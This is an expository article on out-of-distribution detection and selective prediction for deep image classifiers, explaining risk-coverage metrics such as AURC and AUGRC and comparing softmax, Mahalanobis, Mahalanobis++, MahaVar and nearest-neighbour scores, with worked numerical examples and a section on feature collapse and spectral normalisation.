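# Density-based and distance-based out-of-distribution detection for deep classifiers, and whether it improves selective prediction

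## When should a classifier decline to answer, and how is its choice scored?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. By default it returns a class for every input, even one that belongs to no class on the list. In selective prediction, the system accepts the classifier's prediction on some inputs and rejects the rest, which go to a person or a slower model. For classifiers, this is also called selective classification, and the idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s.

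The hard part of selective prediction is choosing which inputs to reject. One family of methods uses the network's final output and rejects inputs whose class probabilities are spread out. Another uses the network's internal representations and rejects inputs whose representation lies far from the training data or in a region where training data are sparse. The best-known methods in this second family are the Mahalanobis score, the nearest-neighbour score and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). Researchers developed them mostly to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A score that detects OOD inputs well may not be good at identifying a classifier's mistakes.

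### From input to class probabilities

A classifier has two stages, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder turns the input x into a feature vector h, a list of numbers. The head multiplies h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

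z = Wh + b

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. For example, in *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common network design for images, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network reduces each image to 512 features and then to ten logits.

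Reducing the 512 features to ten logits discards information. Many changes to the feature vector leave all ten logits unchanged, so a score computed from the features can change when every score computed from the logits stays the same. This is the argument for using the features, but it doesn't establish whether the discarded information is related to which predictions are wrong.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

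The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for rejecting an input. The input may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, where no amount of training data will settle which one the writer meant. Or it may be novel, meaning too unlike anything in the training set. Novel inputs appear when a sensor breaks, the training set missed a rare case, someone built an image to fool the network, or the world has changed since training.

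Ambiguity corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data, so collecting more would not remove it. Novelty corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and would disappear with more. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) similarly describes novelty rejection as applying where there was little or no training data.

The match is only rough. Hendrickx and colleagues also class as ambiguity the mistakes of a model that is too simple, such as a straight-line classifier facing a curved boundary. A better model would fix these mistakes, but more data would not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited training data, epistemic uncertainty about a network's parameters would vanish, while unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment with a classifier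 for airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection based on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

An input can also be familiar but ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large benchmark with a thousand classes, contain several objects and so have more than one defensible label. Li, Lu and colleagues found that networks give these photographs unusually uncertain predictions, even though they come from the training distribution. Conversely, a network that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high probability if the airplane has whatever features distinguish dogs from cats.

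### Covariate shift and new-class shift

Unfamiliar inputs come in two kinds that call for different decisions. In the first, covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats. "Cat" is still one of its classes, so it may well answer correctly.

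Under new-class shift the inputs belong to none of the trained classes. In an example from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a classifier that tells apes from bears receives a picture of a meerkat. Every answer available to it is wrong, so rejection is the only good outcome. (Many papers write "semantic shift" for this, and some write "label shift".)

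If a classifier has no meerkat class, rejecting every meerkat loses no correct answers, but rejecting every painting may lose many, because paintings can show classes it knows. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, therefore count three sources of error that a deployed system has to handle together: mistakes on ordinary inputs, on inputs from unknown classes, and on inputs from known classes that look different from the training data.

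### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

A selective classifier consists of a classifier, a score s(x) and a threshold τ. A higher score means a more suspect input, so the system accepts the prediction when s(x) ≤ τ and rejects it otherwise. Papers that use a "confidence" score flip the sign, but the method is the same. The developer usually chooses the threshold on a small labelled calibration set to meet a target coverage or error rate.

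Two numbers describe the result on N test inputs:

coverage = (number accepted) / N

selective risk = (number accepted and misclassified) / (number accepted)

A strict threshold gives low coverage and, if the score is useful, low selective risk. Loosening the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. Cattelan and Silva (2023) plot this curve for several ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. One network reaches a 2% error rate while answering 61.9% of the images, but another reaches it only at 36.2% coverage. A third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never gets below 5%. At low coverage, its error rate rises as it answers fewer images, so some of its most confident predictions are wrong.

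The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) boils the curve down to one number. Sort the test inputs from least to most suspect, and let Rₖ be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

This is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten inputs wrong. If the score ranks the two errors last, the first eight error rates are 0, the ninth is 1/9 and the tenth is 2/10. AURC is their average, about 0.031, which is the lowest that any ordering of these inputs can give. If the score instead ranks the errors fifth and tenth, the error rates from the fifth input on are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, and AURC rises to about 0.095 even though the classifier and its accuracy are the same.

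AURC values depend on small differences in how they are calculated. Gogulapati uses the formula above and, when several inputs have the same score, averages over their possible orders. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) connects the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, from 1/N to 1. On the ten inputs, this gives 0.023 instead of 0.031. The difference shrinks on large test sets, but it makes AURC values easier to compare within a paper than between papers. AURC is also a single average, so it doesn't show where two curves cross. Liang and colleagues therefore add a partial AURC, which averages only up to a chosen coverage, for medical uses where low error matters more than high coverage.

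### Two repairs to AURC

AURC mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the classifier. An AURC of 0.05 is what a perfect score would earn on a classifier that errs about 30% of the time. It is also what a random score would earn on a classifier that errs 5% of the time. Cattelan and Silva correct for this by placing each AURC on a scale between the best possible ordering and a random one:

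normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (R − AURC*)

Here AURC* is the AURC of the perfect ordering, and R is the classifier's overall error rate, which is also the expected AURC of a random ordering. The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and, on average, 1 for a random one. An earlier fix, excess AURC, only subtracted AURC*, so it still depended on the classifier's error rate.

The other flaw is that AURC weights errors near the front of the queue much more heavily than later ones. An error in place p raises every error rate from Rₚ onward, so its weight in AURC is 1/p + 1/(p+1) + … + 1/N. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also derives this form of the average. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error in first place weighs about 14 times as much as an error in the middle.

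Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that a handful of confident errors can decide a comparison based on the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). In one CIFAR-10 comparison, four confident errors out of 446 total errors produced the main peaks in one method's curve. A rival method scored better on AURC despite having lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking. Such confident errors tended to come from ambiguous or mislabeled images, so AURC was partly measuring label noise.

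Their remedy is to divide by all inputs rather than by the accepted ones:

generalised risk = (number accepted and misclassified) / N

The area under the curve of this quantity against coverage is AUGRC, the average share of all inputs that turn into undetected errors. An error in first place now weighs only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also has an exact link to two simpler quantities. One is the accuracy a. The other is error AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random wrong prediction as more suspect than a random correct one:

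AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The ten inputs show the difference between the measures.

| Places of the two errors | AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th | 0.031 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 7th and 8th | 0.082 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 5th and 10th | 0.095 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Random order, on average | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

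The two middle orderings have the same error AUROC and the same AUGRC. AURC penalises the ordering with an error in fifth place, and so does normalised AURC, because for a given classifier it is only a rescaled AURC. Whether that penalty is a flaw depends somewhat on the use. A hospital that accepts only the most confident half of its predictions has good reason to care about an error in fifth place out of ten.

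The choice of measure matters in practice: when Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by both measures, the top three changed on five of six datasets. Most published comparisons still report AURC, though newer ones often report both. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, reports both for the task of choosing which scans should go to a radiologist.

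### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors

Work on OOD detection uses OOD AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more suspect than a random in-distribution one. (AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) The arithmetic is the same as for error AUROC, but the labels mark where the input came from instead of whether the prediction was wrong.

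In the earlier example of ten inputs with errors in fifth and tenth place, the ninth and tenth inputs could be blurred photographs and the other eight sharp ones like those in the training set. The score would then correctly order all 16 pairs of a blurred and a sharp photograph, so OOD AUROC would be 1. It would correctly order only 12 of the 16 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so error AUROC would be 0.75. A system that rejected the two blurred photographs would discard the correct answer in ninth place and keep the error in fifth, giving a selective risk of 1 in 8. Rejecting the two errors instead would reduce that risk to 0.

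OOD AUROC and error AUROC can disagree completely. If the blurred photographs stay in ninth and tenth place but the errors fall in first and second, OOD AUROC is still 1, error AUROC is 0, and AURC is 0.49, much worse than the 0.20 from rejecting at random. Real scores rarely produce such an extreme result, but the definition of OOD AUROC allows it.

If the OOD inputs come from new classes, the two measures agree more closely, because every OOD input is then an error. They still differ, since even a perfect OOD detector accepts the classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compare two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten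 digits as OOD and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100, but its AURC on CIFAR-100 was worse. For test sets that mix in-distribution and OOD inputs, Li, Sha and colleagues count each accepted OOD input as an error in the selective risk and measure coverage on the in-distribution inputs alone.

Error AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that alters training can make the classifier less accurate but raise its error AUROC, because the added errors are easy to detect. The warning applies to DDU, which regularises the network during training. For such methods, AURC or AUGRC is the safer measure because both also account for the extra errors.

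### The scores to beat

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. As a measure of suspicion it becomes

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Its close relative is the entropy of the softmax probabilities,

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes and almost nothing for the rest, and gives another image 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of four others. MSP treats the two images alike. Entropy finds the second more suspect, at 1.23 against 0.67. The logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, finds the first more suspect, at 0.41 against 1.79, because its two leading classes are so close. On real data MSP and entropy often hardly differ: Gogulapati measured error AUROCs of 0.9230 and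 0.9233 on CIFAR-10.

Neither needs any computation beyond the prediction itself. Cattelan and Silva note that MSP would be the best possible score for avoiding errors if the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities. The outputs are not the true probabilities, but MSP has still performed well as a baseline. Jaeger and colleagues, whose FD-Shifts benchmark compares scores under many kinds of shift, found no published method that beat it across the whole range. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores performed best at detecting misclassified inputs on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs for image classifiers.

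Rounding can still make a rival score look better than the MSP baseline when it isn't. When the top class is very likely, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, so inputs with different logits get tied scores. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an error AUROC of 0.949 for MSP with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with 32-bit numbers.

Poorly scaled logits do similar damage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network that never got below 5% error, has a normalised AURC of 0.44 with MSP. Cattelan and Silva reduced this to 0.17 without retraining by centring the logits, dividing them by a measure of their overall size and using the largest as the confidence score. The network could then reach 2% error at 55.3% coverage. Similar adjustments gave clear gains on 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tried. The plain logit margin, which needs no tuning, already reached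 0.19 on EfficientNet-V2-XL, though it did slightly worse than MSP on VGG16, an older network. A distance score that beats raw MSP on a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL may therefore do so only because the softmax is badly scaled. Comparing the score with the logit margin as well is an easy way to check.

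## How is an input's distance from the training data measured inside a network?

The simplest way to measure how far an input lies from the training data is to take the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from its feature vector to the average feature vector of each class. But some features vary more than others, and many are correlated, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance, introduced in 1936, corrects for this. Lee et al. (2018) turned it into a score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

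### The Mahalanobis score step by step

The score needs a trained classifier and its labelled training set, but no further training of the network:

1. Run all N training inputs through the network and keep the feature vector hᵢ of each.
2. For each class c, average the feature vectors of its members to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix S from all these differences.
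4. For a new input with feature vector h, compute the scaled distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

With yᵢ for the class of training input i, the formulas are

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

s(x) = min_c d_c(h)

Strictly, d_c is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Leaving out the square root doesn't change how the score ranks inputs.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class means at (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The scaled distance from the first class mean to a point (a, b) is then (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

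| Point | Euclidean distance to first mean | d for first class | d for second class | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 91.1 | 4.4 |
| B = (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

Point A is more suspect by Euclidean distance, but point B is more suspect by the Mahalanobis score. B's two features are each within one standard deviation of the class mean, but one is above it and the other below, which is rare for features that normally rise and fall together.

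All classes share one covariance matrix partly because there are too few images to estimate one for each. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 has 512 features and only 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix from one class alone would have no inverse. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids the problem, at the price of assuming that every class forms a cloud of the same shape. (DDU gives each class its own covariance.)

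The score also assumes that each cloud is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a multidimensional bell curve. In that case −½ d_c is the logarithm of the class's density at h, up to a constant, and a large distance means a low density. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by a link to the softmax function. Multiplying out the distance gives

d_c(h) = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, so the class probabilities have the same form as the output of a linear layer followed by softmax. The Mahalanobis score includes the cancelled term. A very large value of this term can put an input extremely far from every class, even when its softmax probability is close to 1.

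Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax probabilities, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features with many other shapes, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. As a check, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer. This is good evidence that the class means are in sensible places, but weaker evidence about the sparse outer regions of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

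### Perturbation, several layers and tuning

Papers on OOD detection often report the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR), which is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR is better.

The basic Mahalanobis score had an FPR of 45.5% on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs. This was lower than the FPR of MSP but much higher than that of ODIN, an earlier method based on softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues closed the gap with two additions.

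One is input perturbation. The method finds the nearest class c and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that shortens the distance to that class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d_c(x))

It then scores x′ instead of x. ODIN does the same with the softmax probability. The shift helps if it moves familiar images toward their class more than it moves unfamiliar ones.

The other addition is to compute a score at several layers of the network, using each layer's own class means and covariance, and take a weighted sum of the scores. Earlier layers respond to simpler properties of the image, such as texture, which the last layer may have discarded.

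| Score (CIFAR-10 against SVHN) | FPR | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| with input perturbation | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on. A deployed system rarely has such a sample, so they also tuned on adversarial images, which are in-distribution images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The FPR on SVHN then rose from 3.6% to 24.2% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a CIFAR-100 network. Both results still beat MSP, but much of the original advantage had depended on tuning with samples of the OOD data.

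Perturbation is also slow, because it needs a gradient through the network and a second pass for each layer. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that researchers have since switched to using only the last layer's features. This version of the score has nothing to tune and can be applied to any downloaded classifier, but how well it works depends entirely on how those features are arranged.

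### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A network's features include many that have little to do with telling its classes apart. Because the Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from all directions, ordinary variation in these features can drown out the few directions where an unfamiliar input stands out. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, correct for this by subtracting a distance that ignores the classes:

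s(x) = min_c d_c(h) − d₀(h)

d₀ uses one Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, with the covariance taken around the overall mean. The difference acts as a likelihood ratio and is large when h fits the training data as a whole much better than it fits any one class.

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The first feature separates the classes, the second is irrelevant to the class, and both have variance 1 within each class. Across the whole training set, the first feature has variance 10 and the second has variance 1. A familiar input at (3, 3.2) has an unusual value of the irrelevant feature, and an unfamiliar input is halfway between the classes at (0, 0).

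| Input | min d_c | d₀ | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, at (3, 3.2) | 10.2 | 11.1 | −0.9 |
| Unfamiliar, at (0, 0) | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

The plain score ranks the familiar input as slightly more suspect. Subtracting d₀ removes the contribution of the irrelevant feature and reverses the order.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets differed clearly along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. Along the remaining directions, their distances were about equal but made up a large part of the total. The relative score raised OOD AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. The largest gain among networks trained from scratch was on DNA sequences, from 0.531 to 0.690. MSP had already reached 0.801 and 0.665 on these two tasks, so most of each gain only brought the distance score level with that baseline.

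The benefit also depends on how the network was trained. On CLINC, a set of user requests whose OOD inputs fall outside the listed intents, a pretrained language model scored 0.755 with the plain score and 0.920 with the relative score. After fine-tuning on the listed intents, the plain score reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the irrelevant features, leaving little for the relative score to subtract.

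The relative score relies on unfamiliar inputs being unusual in the directions that separate the classes. If they are unusual in other directions, the subtraction removes that signal. In the example with two features, an input at (3, 10) is very unusual and gets a plain score of 100, but its relative score is −0.9, the same as the familiar input's. This may be why the relative score sometimes performs much worse than the plain one. On one ImageNet ResNet-50, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR of 49.5% for the plain score and 62.5% for the relative one. Across their 44 ImageNet networks, the two scores had nearly equal FPRs, at 42.5% and 41.8%.

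### Mahalanobis++ and the length of feature vectors

The plain Mahalanobis score's results vary a lot between networks of similar accuracy. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly but has an FPR of 58.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from classes outside ImageNet. Another vision transformer, with 84.5% accuracy, has an FPR of only 31.3%.

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors, ‖h‖. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, nearly all its vectors would have about the same length, close to √(tr S + ‖μ_c‖²), where tr S is the sum of the feature variances. Lengths in SwinV2-B vary far more, both within and between classes. The classes also have different covariances, so the features violate both the Gaussian assumption and the assumption of a shared covariance. In the less accurate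 transformer, lengths roughly match the Gaussian prediction.

Irregular vector lengths distort the score systematically. In SwinV2-B, long vectors get high scores and short vectors get low ones, whether or not the image is familiar. Many OOD images have short vectors, so the detector accepts them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the Mahalanobis score can miss plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly and so produce short vectors. SwinV2-B failed on 10 of 17 easy synthetic image types like these, where failing means an FPR of at least 10%.

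Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The method computes the class means and covariance from the rescaled training vectors, and rescales a new input's vector the same way. With rescaling, SwinV2-B failed none of the 17 tests, and its FPR on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The average FPR over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take these results as a sign that the idea behind the Mahalanobis score was sound, but the raw features had the wrong shape for it.

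Rescaling improves the Gaussian model's fit but doesn't make it exact, and it discards any useful information in the feature vector's length. Three of the 44 networks didn't benefit. Two were transformers whose feature lengths were already regular, and their average FPRs rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third was a ResNet-50, whose average FPR rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

### MahaVar and the spread of distances

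Mahalanobis++ computes a distance to every class and then discards all but the smallest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the rest as well. They found that a familiar image tends to be close to one class and about equally far from all the others, while for an unfamiliar image the nearest class stands out less. The variance of the distances across classes therefore tends to be higher for familiar images, and MahaVar subtracts a multiple of it:

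s(x) = min_c d_c(ĥ) − α · Var_c[d_c(ĥ)]

In the first example, point A's two distances, 4.4 and 91.1, have a variance of about 1,880, while point B's, 10 and 50, have a variance of 400. B is therefore more suspect on both parts of the score.

The theory behind MahaVar rests on neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear late in training. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. In the ideal case with C classes, a familiar input has a squared distance of 0 to its own class and the same value K² to each of the others, so the variance is

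K⁴ · (C − 1) / C²

An unfamiliar input that is about equally far from all the means has a variance near 0.

On ImageNet, MahaVar raised the average OOD AUROC across three networks from 0.878 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.886 and cut the average FPR from 47.4% to 44.7%. The gain shrinks when the features have too few dimensions for the ideal arrangement, in which all class means are equally far apart. A thousand class means need at least 999 dimensions for this, and the ViT-B transformer has 768. Its AUROC rose by only 0.003, compared with 0.012 for each of the other two networks.

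On its own, the variance detects OOD inputs little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.599, because it contains too little information about the distance to the nearest class. Adding it to the combined score can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD data, it raised the FPR from 60.2% to 83.9%.

Kim and Yoon choose MahaVar's α on a validation set of OOD images, which the simpler scores had made unnecessary. They acknowledge that such a set is rarely available in deployment. Dividing the variance by the smallest distance avoids α. On a ResNet-50, the only network they tried it on, this version had a slightly lower FPR than the tuned one (40.0% against 41.3%).

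### The nearest-neighbour score

The nearest-neighbour (KNN) score uses no class means, covariance or class labels. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, keep the training vectors themselves, scaled to unit length. For a new input, they sort the training vectors by Euclidean distance and take the distance to the k-th nearest:

s(x) = ‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

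The distance to the kth nearest training vector is also a rough measure of density. If the k nearest of N training vectors lie within a region of volume V around the input, the density there is about k / (N · V), so a larger distance means a lower density. With thousands of features, a small change in distance changes the volume enormously, so the distance is better for ranking inputs than for estimating density.

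The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or atypical training image makes inputs near it look in-distribution. If k is larger than the number of training images in a class, the k-th neighbour must come from another class, and ordinary members of the small class start to look out-of-distribution. Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k is smaller when fewer vectors are stored, falling from 1,000 to 10 with a random 1% of ImageNet. Kim and Yoon also stored 1% but searched a different range of values, and chose 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-100.

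Unit length matters even more here than for the Mahalanobis score. Without it, the FPR on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. In the network that Sun and colleagues used, familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. (Müller and Hein found that familiar images don't have longer vectors in every network.)

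KNN's advantage is that it does not assume the features are Gaussian. Sun and colleagues applied a standard normality test to the features of each class, and every class failed. With so many training images, however, such a test can detect deviations too small to matter. The detection results are stronger evidence. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the FPR was 87.4% with the Mahalanobis score and 54.7% with KNN. On a second ResNet-50, trained to pull images of the same class together in feature space, the FPR was 63.2% with a Mahalanobis method and 38.5% with KNN.

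Later results suggest that much of the first gap came from scaling the vectors rather than from dropping the Gaussian model. Kim and Yoon's average FPRs on ImageNet make the comparison possible:

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.9% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| KNN | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| MahaVar | 41.3% | 44.5% | 48.5% |

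On the ResNet-50, KNN beats the plain Mahalanobis score by a wide margin, as Sun and colleagues found, but Mahalanobis++ beats KNN by a similar margin. On the two transformers, KNN does worse than even the plain Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, however, KNN had a higher average AUROC (0.918) than Mahalanobis++ (0.908) or MahaVar (0.911).

KNN treats a given distance as equally unusual in every direction and near every class. It may therefore miss an input like B, which breaks the usual relation between two features, and it will reject many images from a class whose images vary widely. KNN also needs enough training vectors to cover the feature space. Heng and Soh, who build versions of both scores that model correct and wrong predictions separately, note that the guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods hold only as the number of samples grows without limit.

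### Memory and time

A Mahalanobis detector stores one mean per class and one covariance matrix, whatever the size of the training set. The relative version stores a second matrix. KNN stores a vector for every training image it keeps. At four bytes per number, this comes to:

| Score | CIFAR-10, 512 features | ImageNet, 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++, MahaVar | 1.1 MB | 25 MB |
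| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.1 MB | 42 MB |
| KNN, all training images | 102 MB | 10.5 GB |
| KNN, 1% of training images | 1.0 MB | 105 MB |

Keeping only 1% of the training images barely changes detection accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the FPR was 54.3% with the sample and 54.7% with the full set. A sample that small is riskier for CIFAR-100, where it leaves about five images per class.

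All the scores require one pass over the training set to collect the features. For each new input, the Mahalanobis score then takes about 6 million multiplications on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, if the detector computes S⁻¹μ_c for every class in advance. An exact KNN search through all the ImageNet training vectors takes about 2.6 billion. Sun and colleagues nevertheless measured KNN as faster, reporting 7.0 milliseconds per image for MSP, 10.3 for KNN with the full training set and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis score. This is probably because they ran KNN with a library built for fast search. With the 1% sample, KNN took 7.0 milliseconds, the same as MSP. MahaVar adds no measurable delay to Mahalanobis++, because it reuses distances that the detector has already computed.

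## Why can an unfamiliar input look familiar to a network, and what can be done?

Distance scores work only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs unusual feature vectors, which ordinary training doesn't require. Training rewards the network for separating the known classes, so it can discard any input property that doesn't help with that. An OOD input that differs from the training data only in discarded properties gets a feature vector similar to those of training inputs, so no score computed from these features can flag it. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

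In their example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. Apart from a few flipped labels, the class depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best classifier ignores x₂. Its only feature might be h = x₁. The input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual, but its feature is 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0). Both inputs therefore get the same Mahalanobis and KNN scores.

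Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ means. If x₂ is a patient's blood test result, a value of 1000 should be flagged, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one applies. A remedy that makes the network preserve x₂ will do so even when x₂ is irrelevant, which can make accurate classification harder.

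*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a network trained only on cats and dogs and given a picture of a mouse. In the earlier layers, the mouse's representation is clearly different from a cat's. By the last layer, the difference has almost vanished, and the network classifies the mouse as a cat with high confidence.

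### A lower and an upper bound on distances

The usual remedy is to make distances between feature vectors follow distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the network should satisfy

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. A function with both bounds is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have feature vectors that are some distance apart. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so a little noise in the pixels can't move an image far across feature space.

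In the small example, h = x₁ satisfies the upper bound but not the lower one, because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart but have the same feature. Adding x₂ as a weak second feature, h = (x₁, 0.1 · x₂), gives L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1. The second feature is then 100 for the unusual input and has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data, so a Mahalanobis score easily flags the input.

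### Spectral normalisation and residual connections

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which this multiplication can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this factor, σ, at every training step and scales the matrix down if it exceeds a chosen cap c:

W ← (c / σ) · W, if σ > c

Suppose W scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5. With c = 1, spectral normalisation divides every weight by 3, so the two factors become 1 and 0.17. This enforces the upper bound but shrinks the second direction further, so spectral normalisation alone does not prevent collapse.

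The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is the part that the network learns. If g stretches distances by at most α, with α below 1, it can't cancel the copy of x:

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖

A block could erase x₂ in the small example only by learning g(x) = (0, −x₂), which has a stretch of 1. With α = 0.9, the block can shrink x₂ to a tenth of its size but can't remove it.

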